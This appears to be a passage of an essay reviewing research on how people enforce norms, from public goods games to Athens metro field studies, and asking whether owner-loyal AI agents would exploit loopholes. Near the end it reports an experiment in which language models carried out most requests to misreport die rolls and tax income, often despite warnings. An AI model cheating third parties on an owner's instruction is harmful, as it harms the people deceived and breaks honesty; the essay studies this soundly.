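Under the stronger sanctions in New South Wales, non-contributors lost more, but players were not noticeably harsher towards contributors. This offers some reassurance about cheap sanctions, but the result may not hold in Muscat or Athens. The students were Australian, and in the 16-city experiment Melbourne had less antisocial punishment than any city except Boston.

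Onlookers may be more careful than group members about punishing. In Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, one player could take money from another, and a third party with uncertain evidence decided whether to punish. The third party was more likely to punish when the evidence was better, but the amount of harm and the size of the sanction had no effect. Potential takers responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. A loyal AI agent would weigh both, so rare but heavy sanctions should deter it better than they deter people.

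People also seem to care who holds the power to punish. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move between groups with different arrangements for punishment. The popularity of a central authority depended on the combination of how well players could observe one another's contributions and whether cooperators were safe from punishment.

### Testing 360 versions of the game

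Because so many conditions affect the result, testing them one at a time is slow and can mislead. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied 14 features of the game at once. They tested 360 versions with 7,100 people recruited online, who played in groups of 2 to 20 for up to 30 rounds. Each version with punishment was paired with an otherwise identical version without it.

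Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the players' tokens in the first wave of experiments and from 74% to 82% in the second, but it lowered average earnings. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone does. On this scale, punishment lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop was of borderline statistical significance. The effect on earnings varied widely between versions of the experiment. In the second wave, punishment lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

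Letting players talk through a chat window mattered most. Scrambling the chat data raised the errors of the researchers' best statistical model by 60%, more than three times as much as scrambling any other feature. Longer games made punishment work better only when players could talk. The experiment doesn't show why, but Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players may use chat to agree on what they expect of one another and avoid punishing one free rider too much and another too little.

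This is probably the most encouraging laboratory result for Hanson, who expects robots to coordinate, since agents can exchange messages far faster than people in a chat window. But chat may work because people who talk come to like one another or feel bound by what they have said. If so, faster messages between agents loyal to their owners would not reproduce its effect.

The ratio between what a sanction costs and what it takes away hardly helped to predict the results. That is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement that Nikiforakis and Normann found. Both findings may be right, because the Royal Holloway players could not talk and everything except the ratio stayed fixed, whereas in the larger experiment the ratio was one of 14 features that varied. Alsobay and colleagues also mention that their model may have picked up chance patterns in the data about this feature. In either case,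 the larger experiment is a reason not to expect much from cheaper sanctions alone.

It should also make people cautious about predicting what agents will do. The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to forecast the results of the second wave. The academics did no better than the public, and nobody in either group beat the statistical model.

### What the game leaves out

The stakes in these games are tiny. At Royal Holloway a token was worth 4 pence, so Anna could take 12 pence from Dan by giving up 4. Players earned about £11 for fifty minutes. It is hard to know whether someone who pays 4 pence to punish a stranger would risk losing a customer or a job, or spend an afternoon on the telephone, to do the same. If agents make complaining almost effortless, these games may resemble enforcement by agents more than enforcement by people.

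Most groups had three or four members, so each person made up a large share of the witnesses. Even the largest groups, with 20 players, were far smaller than an online marketplace, where an agent can easily assume that somebody else will act.

The experimenter also gives players a means of punishment, a button that takes a fixed sum from whomever they choose, and the target cannot refuse to pay. A shopper has to find something she can take away that Harriet would mind losing. But players can't use some of the sanctions that people rely on most, such as gossip or refusing to deal with someone again. Results from the game may therefore understate norm enforcement in a village and overstate it in a supermarket.

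Finally, violators in these games have few ways to deceive the others. Everyone knows that contributing helps the group, and the computer reports each contribution, usually without error. Any errors are random, not arranged by Dan. He can't persuade the others that keeping 20 tokens was generous, make Ben look like the free rider, or leave after one bad round and return as a newcomer under a new name, all of which Robbie could try.

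## Field studies of how people enforce norms

To find out how often people punish strangers outside the laboratory, researchers have broken norms on purpose in public places and counted the reactions.

### Pushing into real queues

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested Russell's example almost exactly. For *Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines* (1986), he and his colleagues had assistants push into 129 queues at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, the assistant walked up between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, stepped in and faced forward. The assistant left when somebody objected, or after a minute.

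Somebody reacted, even if only with a dirty look, in about half the queues when one intruder pushed in and in 91% when two pushed in together. Two intruders delay everyone twice as much and are harder to excuse, but the experiment can't show which mattered more. Across all the queues, people spoke up in 21%, used hostile looks or gestures in 15%, and did something physical in 10%, from tapping the intruder on the shoulder to pushing the intruder out.

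In some queues, Milgram's team also placed one or two assistants who queued properly but stood directly behind the intruder and said nothing. With two of them there, reactions to a single intruder fell to 5%. Yet everyone further back still lost a place, and as Jarrett (2008) notes in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, the delay was the same wherever in front of them the intruder got in. People apparently regard objecting as the job of whoever stands right behind the intruder, and if that person keeps quiet, hardly anyone else objects. This is a difficulty for Hanson, because most of his watchful robots would be standing further back.

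The penalty was also very mild, since an intruder who met an objection just left. Suppose Robbie gains Harriet five turns if nobody objects and wastes one turn if somebody does. If people object half the time, Robbie gains her 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 turns per attempt on average, so it should always try. Objections deter it only if they come more than five times in six. A human queue-jumper also feels embarrassed, which may be why less frequent objections can deter people.

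People can get angry at queue-jumpers even when they lose no time themselves. Jarrett reports a study by Marie Helweg-Larsen and Barbara LoMonaco in which fans queuing for U2 concerts were equally upset whether somebody pushed in ahead of them or behind them. An AI agent that considered only its owner's place in the queue would ignore anyone who pushed in behind its owner.

An enforcer would also have to recognise the exceptions to a norm. *Cutting in Lines Social Norms in Queues* (2016) points out that people accept some queue-jumping, and that it can benefit both the customers and the business. Most people would let someone with a train to catch go ahead. If agents learned that this excuse worked, they would use it for every owner, whether or not it was true.

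### Breaking the rules in the Athens metro

Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm enforcement in the city*, staged 300 violations at the main metro station in Athens, which hundreds of thousands of passengers use every day. In half of the violations, an assistant stood on the left of an escalator, where people expect to walk, and blocked the person behind. The assistant ignored the first request to move, so that only passengers who insisted counted as enforcing the norm. In the other half, an assistant dropped a ball of paper or a plastic bottle in front of somebody walking along a corridor. Each violation had only one obvious person to respond to it, which reduced the temptation to leave it to others.

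The researchers also described one of the two situations to each of 150 other passengers and asked how they would react.

| | Blocking the escalator | Dropping litter |
|---|---|---|
| Violators whom somebody confronted | 19% | 4% |
| Passengers who said it would bother them | 45% | 91% |
| Passengers who said they would confront the violator | 29% | 19% |

Twice as many people minded littering as minded someone being on the wrong side of the escalator, but far fewer did anything about it. Among those who were bothered but would not speak up, the most common reason was fear of retaliation, given by 72% for litter and 45% for the escalator. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that someone on the wrong side of an escalator may not know the rule, whereas everybody knows not to litter, so a person who does it probably doesn't care what others think and might react aggressively. However, passengers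 confronted men 1.90 metres tall about as often as men 1.70 metres tall, which is surprising if they feared a fight.

Athenians are not unusually reluctant to punish in the laboratory. In the Athens sessions of the 16-city experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, 89% of players paid to punish somebody, whereas 12% of the people who saw a violation in the metro enforced the norm. The gap is too large to dismiss, although it exaggerates the difference in willingness to punish, because a player had several rounds and three possible targets while a passenger had one chance.

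AI agents could remove much of the fear. An agent that reports a litterer to the station doesn't have to stand next to him, and if the report is anonymous, the litterer doesn't know whom to blame. This would help most in cases like the litter, where many people object silently, and would help little in cases like the escalator, where over half the passengers didn't mind.

### Refusing to help

Passengers who won't confront a norm violator may still refuse to help him. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014), in *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field*, found that strangers used both responses. When people could withhold help, they confronted violators less often. They also did not reward those who did confront them. *How do we punish norm violators?* (2014), a university's account of the research, adds that strangers were more likely to refuse help to male violators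 than to female ones. In it, Rockenbach concludes that it "remains open" why people still choose direct confrontation.

A loyal agent can easily punish a violator by withholding help, since this saves its owner trouble. But a loyal agent would help a stranger only if its owner gained something in return. If everyone's agents behave this way, violators receive no free help that agents could withhold.

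In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field* (2016), the same three researchers report that people were no more likely to confront violators or withhold help from them when the violation was worse, though they feared retaliation more. Suppose Harriet loses an average of 1 to sanctions for each violation, whether small or large. If a small violation gains her 0.5 and a large one gains her 5, Robbie will avoid the small one and commit the large one. Agents that enforced norms as people do would therefore discourage minor rudeness better than serious harm.

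Rates of confrontation also differ between places. Fradera (2016) describes a version of the littering experiment that the sociologists Joël Berger and Debra Hevenstone ran at crowded transit stops in Switzerland and New York. People enforced the norm more often in Switzerland, but they generally preferred grumbling to confronting anyone.

### Gossip in daily life

Staged violations involve strangers, while many of the people who annoy us are colleagues, relatives and neighbours. For *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (2020), Molho and colleagues collected 1,507 reports from 257 people about violations and how they had responded. People were more likely to confront an offender if they were the victim, had more power than the offender, or valued the relationship. They were more likely to gossip if the violation was severe, or if they had less power, cared less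 about the offender, or felt disgusted. Molho and colleagues interpret this as people weighing the benefit of changing someone's behaviour against the risk of retaliation.

A loyal agent could make that calculation on its owner's behalf, and would probably reach similar answers. It would confront a supplier its owner needs every week, because the owner would benefit if the supplier improved. It would at most leave a bad review of a stranger.

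People around the world differ on which sanctions are appropriate. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021), Eriksson and colleagues asked people to rate confrontation, ostracism and gossip as responses. People in richer countries rated gossip as more appropriate, and physical confrontation as less appropriate, than people in poorer countries did. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may not think of gossip as punishment, because it involves talking to a third person and not to the violator. The violations that such surveys ask about can be seen in a related study, *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* (2024), whose scenarios included an animation of somebody using up a shared resource, singing in a library, and reading a newspaper at the cinema.

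This is fairly encouraging for Hanson. Agents would be best at passing on information, and people in rich countries, who will probably own most of the early agents, already find that more acceptable than a confrontation in a shop. But the survey measured opinions about gossip between people. Someone who is fine with complaining to a friend about a rude customer may feel differently about a thousand agents keeping a permanent record of the complaint.

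### Ranchers in Shasta County

Enforcement among strangers is patchy, but some communities have kept order for generations with little help from courts. Robert Ellickson, a law professor, studied one in Shasta County, California, for *Order Without Law* (1991). Cattle there sometimes strayed onto neighbours' land, and their owner's legal duty to pay for the damage depended on whether the county had declared the area open or closed range. Coase had used straying cattle as his example of private bargaining, so Ellickson expected neighbours to know the legal rule and bargain around it.

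Most of them ignored the law and believed that a good neighbour keeps control of his own animals, a norm they applied in both kinds of area. People put up with small amounts of damage and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. A rancher whose cow had eaten somebody's hay might later help mend a fence. If an owner did nothing, neighbours complained to him, then gossiped about him, and finally threatened or harmed his animals, but they very rarely sued.

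This worked because neighbours expected to deal with each other for decades, over fences, water and many other things, so they could settle debts later. Everyone knew who owned which cattle. They also agreed on what a good neighbour does, and news travelled quickly. Ellickson theorises that "close-knit" groups like this develop norms that benefit their members overall, though not necessarily outsiders.

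AI agents would be excellent at keeping the accounts, because they can remember millions of dealings, while a rancher can remember only those with a few dozen neighbours. In a trade where the same firms meet every week, such as florists and flower wholesalers, agents could probably reproduce much of what Ellickson saw. But the accounts mattered because the ranchers would need each other again. A shopper who has lost a place to Robbie may never meet Harriet again, so even a perfect record of the debt would not give him a way to collect it.

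This limit also appeared in Shasta County. When a motorist hit a cow on the highway, the parties were usually strangers, and they turned to insurers and lawyers. One large-scale rancher repeatedly let his cattle stray and largely ignored his neighbours' complaints. Gossip failed to control him, and the neighbours eventually went to the county's elected supervisors, who declared the area closed range in 1973. He resembles an AI agent's owner who doesn't care what anybody thinks of her.

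### Turkana warriors

The Turkana, herders in East Africa, enforce norms in much larger groups without a central government. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011) studied 88 Turkana cattle raids. Each raiding party had several hundred men, many of whom were not relatives or everyday acquaintances. A man who hangs back during the fighting still benefits if the raid succeeds, so the temptation to free-ride is strong, and some men do desert or act as cowards.

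Mathew and Boyd, writing with Bowles and Richerson, summarise what happens next in a reply to Guala. Members of the community discuss whether the man broke a norm. If they decide that he did, men of his own age group beat him. He may not have harmed these men, and they give up time and may damage friendships by taking part. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) discusses the Turkana while describing arrangements that fall between a private promise and a modern contract. In these arrangements, third parties punish in an organised way without a publicly funded police force.

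The Turkana therefore enforce norms without the close acquaintance that the ranchers relied on. Public discussion settles whether an act was wrong, much as the institution does in Hadfield and Weingast's model. Custom assigns the punishment to the offender's age-mates, so they can't easily claim that it is someone else's job.

A population of AI agents would start with neither, but people could supply both. A marketplace could appoint a panel to judge complaints and then assign the sanction to particular agents, for instance by requiring the next ten sellers Harriet approaches to refuse her. Each would lose one sale. This would work only if the marketplace checked that they refused and could expel those who didn't, since loyal agents feel no duty towards their age-mates. It would also require knowing that the buyer was Harriet.

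### Guala's criticism of the laboratory evidence

Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, doubts that people sustain cooperation outside the laboratory by punishing others at a loss to themselves. In *Reciprocity* (2012), he accepts that the experiments measure something real about people's motives, but he found no good evidence of such punishment sustaining cooperation in studies of small societies without rulers, except in conflicts over sex.

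Guala's best evidence comes from the anthropologist Polly Wiessner, who collected 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi, hunter-gatherers in Botswana. Most involved only words. Physical confrontation occurred in 2%, with no serious injuries. Wiessner counted negative consequences for the punisher in 8%, but Guala objects that these include losing a friendship or a group member, and he estimates punishers' material losses at about zero. The Hadza of Tanzania usually deal with a lazy or stingy person by moving camp.

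Guala also retells a story about the Mbuti of central Africa, who hunt by driving animals into a line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly put his net in front of the others' and caught the first animal. The others mocked him, and one told him he was welcome to leave if he was too important to be their equal. Cephu's group had too few families to hunt alone, so he apologised. The others took all his meat, but somebody later brought him food.

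The people who punished Cephu gained from it because they ate the food they took from him, so they had no second-order free-riding problem to overcome. AI agents loyal to their owners would have joined in readily, but they would have done so just as readily if Cephu had been innocent, provided they could get away with it.

Between about 1200 and 1800, many villages in Trentino, in northern Italy, adopted written charters to stop people from overgrazing common pastures. To encourage enforcement, the villages let guards keep a third of each fine they imposed and rewarded villagers who reported violations. The charters restricted the sale of grazing rights and let newcomers in only if a large majority agreed, so members knew that they and their heirs would be dealing with each other for a long time. Large villages and those that outsiders could easily reach were more likely to adopt a charter.

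An online marketplace could copy most of a charter, including the paid guards, the fixed membership and the rewards for reporting. But there is some evidence against paying people to enforce norms. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when third parties earned money by punishing, the people they punished contributed less to others afterwards. Alam and Rai think this happens because the target can't tell whether the punisher disapproves or just wants the money. If the punisher were a loyal agent, the target would know that the agent was enforcing the norm for its owner's benefit. The motive may not matter if the target is also a loyal agent, which would respond to the size of the sanction instead, but many targets will be people.

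### Replies to Guala

Bowles, Boyd and colleagues answer that Guala's standard for costly punishment is too strict. They count punishment as costly whenever the punisher loses more than he personally gains from it, even if the loss is tiny and many people share it. They also give cases in which the loss was large. Elders of the Aranda in central Australia sometimes assigned young men to execute a wrongdoer, and in two recorded cases the dead man's relatives killed the executioners. The Walbiri, also in Australia, appointed people to protect the punisher from revenge.

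They add that behaviour in experiments predicts behaviour outside them. Brazilian shrimp fishers who contributed more in a public goods game also cut larger holes in their traps, letting young shrimp escape so that everyone would catch more later. This is good evidence that the games measure willingness to cooperate, but not that they measure willingness to punish.

Adams and Mullen reply that sanctions that seem harmless to the punisher may not be, since people trust gossips less and employers often retaliate against whistle-blowers. Marco Casari, whose research on the charters Guala relies on, reports that people in Trentino recently cut down 1,800 young grapevines overnight, apparently to punish the owner. Casari also argues that people outside the laboratory can choose among many responses, so if they seldom confront anyone at a loss to themselves, they may have found a better option.

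Both sides of the argument describe groups that decide together and spread the burden of punishment, and neither thinks that communities depend on lone individuals who accept a heavy loss to punish a stranger. For Hanson, this means that the word "coordinate" matters more than the word "watch". In the field, groups coordinated through meetings, charters and customs built up over generations, and their members could not easily leave.

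### Few punishments or few violations

Counting punishments can't show how strong enforcement is. If two villages each punish two violations a year, but one has 100 violations and the other has only two, the chance that a violation is punished is 2% in the first and 100% in the second. Trentino's guards seldom fined members of their own village. Guala suggests that members nearly always obeyed or that neighbours dealt with them by scolding and gossip, but the records don't show which explanation is right.

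Staging the violations solves this problem because the researchers know exactly how many there were, but it doesn't show why other people comply. In Athens, passengers confronted only 4% of litterers, yet Balafoutas and Nikiforakis describe the city's metro stations as noticeably free of litter. In NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*, Nikiforakis says that fear of punishment is "almost certainly not the entire story" of why strangers cooperate. The metro employs cleaners, but most passengers presumably used the bins even though hardly anyone would have stopped them from littering.

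## Whether people hold back without punishment, and when a machine acts for them

Metro passengers who use the bins when nobody would stop them from littering may be acting from conscience, or from a habit they learned because other people once punished them for littering. The difference matters for AI agents, which could learn to avoid punishment but have nothing in place of a conscience unless a developer supplies it.

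Matthew Barnett and Steven Byrnes argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2024. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposed letting AI agents with their own goals hold property and make contracts, so that they would gain more by trading with people than by stealing from them. These agents would serve themselves rather than an owner, but like a loyal agent with an indifferent owner, they would not care about strangers.

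Byrnes objected on 10 December that people rarely look for deceptive strategies, because nearly everyone has a strong inner wish to fit into their culture. Barnett replied the same day that people don't look because such strategies usually fail, since societies have evolved ways of punishing them. If deception reliably worked, he argued, people would copy successful cheats until cheating became normal. He gave the example of students using ChatGPT to cheat at school, which spread because it works. Schools may respond by making pupils do their work under supervision. In his view, people came to respect property and contracts only after those institutions existed, and rational AI agents facing the same problems should develop similar motives.

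Byrnes answered on 12 December that he never considers stealing, so he doesn't weigh the risk. He suspects that anyone who spent months looking for ways to profit from dishonesty would find some with a negligible chance of getting caught. He also argued that enforcement depends on conscience. By his rough estimate, 1% of people don't care about norms, and the other 99% will shame and punish them even at some loss to themselves. If the proportions were reversed, most police and judges would also be looking for ways to profit from dishonesty.

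How many violators get away with it depends on the proportion of people who have a conscience. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, everyone without a conscience commits one violation a week and everyone with a conscience has time to pursue one. If 10 people lack a conscience, there are 99 willing enforcers for each violation. If 990 lack one, the other 10 can pursue only 10 of the 990 violations, and about 99% of violators get away with it.

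This is a serious problem for Hanson's reply to Russell, because a population of loyal agents looks like the second town. Byrnes accepts that ruthless agents can still cooperate if somebody with enough power over them watches them closely. But the watcher would need a reason to do the job honestly.

Barnett accepts that people become personally motivated to respect norms, and Byrnes accepts that culture supplies the norms. They disagree about whether that motivation would last if people gained by breaking norms. Experiments can't run for generations, but they can show what people do when they would gain by breaking a rule and nobody will punish them.

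### A red light that nobody enforces

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) uses a game that gives players almost no reason to follow its rule. Each player sits alone at a computer and moves a circle across the screen, past a red traffic light. Players start with $1, which shrinks by 5 cents a second. The rule is to wait for the green light, which takes 12 seconds, but players are also told that they earn most by going as fast as possible. Players who go through on red harm nobody and are not punished.

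About 70% of players waited. The share was 58% when players first had to answer questions about what each choice would earn them. Waiting cost players roughly half the money they could have had.

Some of them may have waited because they expected others to wait. Gächter and colleagues asked a separate group whether they would wait if different shares of the other players did. About 20% would wait whatever others did, 34% would never wait, and 31% would wait only if enough others did. The rest gave answers with no clear pattern.

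In another version, players could see how up to six earlier players had behaved. Seeing one rule-breaker in a group of two or more reduced the share who waited by about eight percentage points, while seeing everyone obey made little difference. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also found that seeing others break rules leads people to break them. These findings partly support Barnett's claim that people copy cheats. But even when all six earlier players went through on red, 55% of people still waited, compared with 77% of those who saw nobody else.

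The last set of experiments added reasons to obey, one at a time. The right-hand column of this table shows what an agent would do if its owner cared only about the money.

| What happens to a player who goes through on red | People who waited | Loyal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | Goes |
| A charity loses a $1 donation | 61% | Goes |
| The same, and a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | Goes |
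| The same, but with a 90% chance | 78% | Waits |

A player who goes through on red keeps about twice as much as one who waits. With a 10% chance of losing everything, going through still earns, on average, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times as much as waiting. With a 90% chance, it earns only 0.2 times as much.

The agent would therefore behave worse than most people when punishment is unlikely and better than people when it is likely. The people hardly reacted to the weak punishment, and more than a fifth of them still broke the rule when they would almost certainly lose everything for it. A city of loyal agents could be more orderly than a city of people if sanctions were strong and reliable enough, but it would be much less orderly with the patchy enforcement researchers saw in the Athens metro.

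The game is limited because most of the players were American online workers with about 50 cents at stake, and some may have waited to please the experimenter. Gächter and colleagues reply that rules always involve someone asking for something, so this wish to comply is part of what they set out to study.

A bigger limitation for Russell's argument is that the players were respecting a stated rule. A diner who books five tables and cancels four may never have heard of a rule against it. In that case only concern for the restaurant would hold her back, and in the experiment the threat to the charity raised the share who waited by only six or seven percentage points. Respect for rules probably protects queues quite well, because everybody knows the rule, but it protects much less against a harmful trick that nobody has used before.

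### Lying when nobody can check

Whether people lie for money is a better test of conscience than whether they follow a pointless rule, since nearly everyone has learned that lying is wrong. In a common experiment, people roll a die in private, report the result, and are paid more for higher numbers. The researcher can't tell whether any one person lied but can compare the group's reports with the results expected from fair dice.

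*Preferences for Truth-telling*, a working paper by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016, revised 2019), combined 90 such studies covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the most someone could get by lying is set at $1, honest reports would typically earn about 50 cents on average, and people took home 62 cents. The pattern held when the payments were up to 500 times larger and when people reported up to 50 times. People also behaved much the same in almost a dozen studies where the money came from another participant rather than the experimenter.

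Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. In one, people drew from an urn and could falsely claim to have drawn the winning colour. When the real chance of drawing it rose from 10% to 60%, the share who lied increased by almost 30 percentage points. People apparently care about whether they look honest, since a claim to have won is less suspicious when most people really do win. A dislike of lying alone would not explain the increase, because it would be equally strong in both cases.

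People also exaggerated less when a computer made the draw and the researchers could see the true result, even though the procedure protected participants' identities and nobody punished them. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

The wish to be seen as honest falls between Byrnes's position and Barnett's, because it depends on other people's opinions but not on their actions. A loyal agent would care about its owner's reputation only as much as the owner did, and only when someone might link the owner to the act.

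Someone who shares Barnett's view could still argue that people bring habits into the laboratory from a world that punishes liars, and that twenty minutes without punishment is too short to break those habits.

### Diplomats who could park anywhere

Diplomats at the United Nations in New York had much longer to lose such habits. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used their unpaid tickets to compare people from many countries who lived in the same city and were all free to break the same rule.

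Diplomats from countries that surveys rate as more corrupt had significantly more unpaid parking violations. *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the study by Fisman and Miguel, reports that these differences persisted over time. Diplomats from countries with stronger norms did not all start parking illegally once they learned they could do so without punishment. This is good evidence for Byrnes's claim that norms keep influencing people after the threat of punishment is gone. It also supports Barnett's claim that culture shapes these motives, since diplomats from different countries share the same human biology.

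In 2002, the authorities gained the power to confiscate parking violators' diplomatic plates, and unpaid violations fell sharply. Many of the diplomats whose consciences had not stopped them from parking illegally were therefore able to park legally.

The diplomats may have risked some punishment before then. An ambassador could have disciplined staff who embarrassed the country, and ambassadors from less corrupt countries may have been stricter. The differences between countries would then reflect their own enforcement as well as conscience. Fisman and Miguel also found more violations among officials from countries where the public viewed the United States less favourably, which suggests that people hold back partly out of regard for those they would inconvenience.

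This evidence and the experiments support Russell's claim that people hold back for reasons a loyal agent may lack. But his suggestion that people lack the ingenuity to exploit loopholes explains little here, because it takes no ingenuity to go through a red light on a screen, report a six or park in front of a fire hydrant.

### Asking a machine to cheat

A loyal agent takes its preferences from its owner, so it could adopt her scruples too, as Russell assumed. Whether it adopts them depends on how she instructs it.

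In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), Americans reported ten die rolls shown on a screen and earned 1 cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple computer program that reported for them.

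| How people reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions reduce the moral discomfort of cheating because people can turn a dial towards profit and leave the lying to the program. They can hardly avoid noticing the lie if they have to tell the program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 2. The figures were almost the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to use the program and about half did.

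The dial probably exaggerates the effect. It had seven settings and only one counted as fully honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as fully honest about 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they measured how much people inflated the reports instead of counting who was fully honest.

People will often give AI agents goals, because explaining every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Harriet might never sabotage the secretary-general's plane herself but still tell Robbie to make sure she gets to her anniversary dinner. Her conscience affects which plan Robbie chooses only if Robbie works out what she would think of each one, rather than just pursuing the goal.

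There was less cheating when people gave instructions in ordinary language than when they used the dial. Of the 390 people who wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter said they had asked for some dishonesty, and they asked for no more from machines than from human agents. Köbis and colleagues also ran a tax task, in which people had to declare money they had earned and 35% of the declared income went to the Red Cross. People intended machines to declare 83% of the income and human agents to declare 85%. Both tasks were simple enough that the writers could easily see how to cheat, so they knew what they were asking for, whereas someone who asks an agent to find the cheapest flight may have no idea what it will do.

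Delegation can also make people more considerate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports this in a game where group members must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Everyone in that game benefits if the group succeeds, but Harriet gains nothing when the queue moves fairly.

### Human agents who refuse

A person who works for Harriet may refuse to harm others for her. To measure how much difference this makes, Köbis and colleagues sent the written instructions to both human agents and language models. The human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more if they complied. Many reported honestly instead. The models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

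If 20 of every 100 owners asked for full cheating, human agents would cheat for 5 to 8 of them and these models for 12 to 19. Cheating could therefore double without owners becoming greedier, and it would increase further if people delegated more often because machines made it easy.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 or 2024, and current models may refuse more often. Short written requests also differ greatly from the long tasks that agents now carry out. But these requests were for plain lies, which developers have tried to train models not to tell. Models would presumably refuse less often if asked to do something lawful but inconsiderate.

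Köbis and colleagues also tested whether three kinds of warning would stop the models from cheating: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, a reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting it. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating after any of them. In the die task, the other three models usually kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the user's message.

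Developers can't easily rely on that kind of ban, because someone has to foresee and name each form of cheating, and Russell's loophole principle concerns acts that nobody has foreseen. A human agent who feels that an act is wrong can refuse to do it, even if nobody described it in advance.

Owners may not want agents with scruples. In an experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people saw how different agents had reported die rolls and could pick one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar result from Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber. When people could choose a human agent to decide how much to give away on their behalf, they tended to choose the agents who gave least. Rohin Shah's imagined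 employer, who replaces a law-abiding chauffeur with one who will speed, therefore seems realistic.

However, after trying the tasks both ways, 74% of participants said they would rather do them themselves in future, and honest people felt this most strongly. An owner who can easily decline to delegate may keep more control over what she does to others. But if mainly honest people decline, the owners who do use agents will be less honest than the general population.

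### Who gets the blame

Punishment can still restrain an owner who feels no guilt, provided that other people hold her responsible. Unfortunately, delegation seems to weaken this too.

In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), one person either chose between a fair and an unfair division of money or handed the choice to somebody else, and others could then punish. People who handed over the choice largely escaped punishment when the other person chose the unfair division, and the chance to shift responsibility was a strong motive for delegating. Harriet could benefit from this without planning to. If she tells Robbie to sort out her evening and it harms other people, those who would have been furious with her for doing the same thing might instead be annoyed with the robot.

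In that experiment, there was another person to blame. Laboratory results in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) suggest that people avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The opposite might have been expected, since onlookers can't make a machine suffer and could put all the blame back on its owner.

People don't seem to hold the decision to delegate against someone, either. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants played games with partners whose choices a language model sometimes made. They treated partners who had chosen to use the model about as well as partners whom the model had replaced at random. Their behaviour towards the two groups scored 0.53 and 0.55, respectively, on an index of considerate behaviour. They also generally thought it appropriate to delegate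 openly. This suggests that Harriet would lose little goodwill just by sending Robbie, but it doesn't show how participants would have reacted if a partner had used the model to cheat them.

Blame is easier to restore than guilt. A shopper may feel that it is silly to be angry with Harriet for what a robot did, but an enforcing agent could apply its sanction to the owner's account every time. Courts already do something similar, as when Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot. It is still hard to give the enforcing agent's owner a reason to enforce.

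### Losing either restraint can be enough

When a machine acts for an owner, it probably weakens both conscience and norm enforcement, though the evidence is better for conscience. Köbis and colleagues observed effects on both the people giving instructions and the agents receiving them. The evidence on blame comes from a few laboratory games with human punishers, and people may become less forgiving as they get used to agents.

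Many owners hold back only because they face both guilt and sanctions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawful but harmful act would gain Harriet 10. If she did it herself, she would feel guilt as unpleasant as losing 7 and could expect sanctions of 5, a total loss of 12, so she holds back. Sending Robbie instead would make the act worthwhile if it halved either her guilt, reducing the total to 8.5, or the sanctions, reducing it to 9.5.

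The other side may be using machines too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Harriet might feel bad about misleading a florist but not about letting Robbie mislead the florist's software, even though the florist loses the same amount.

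Sanctions would then have to replace conscience as well as deter the people they already deter. New York's experience with the diplomats suggests this can work when someone controls something the violator needs. The city could take the plates off a diplomat's car, so it didn't have to make anyone ashamed of blocking a street. An online marketplace could similarly suspend Harriet's account, but standing in a supermarket queue requires no account or licence that could be suspended.

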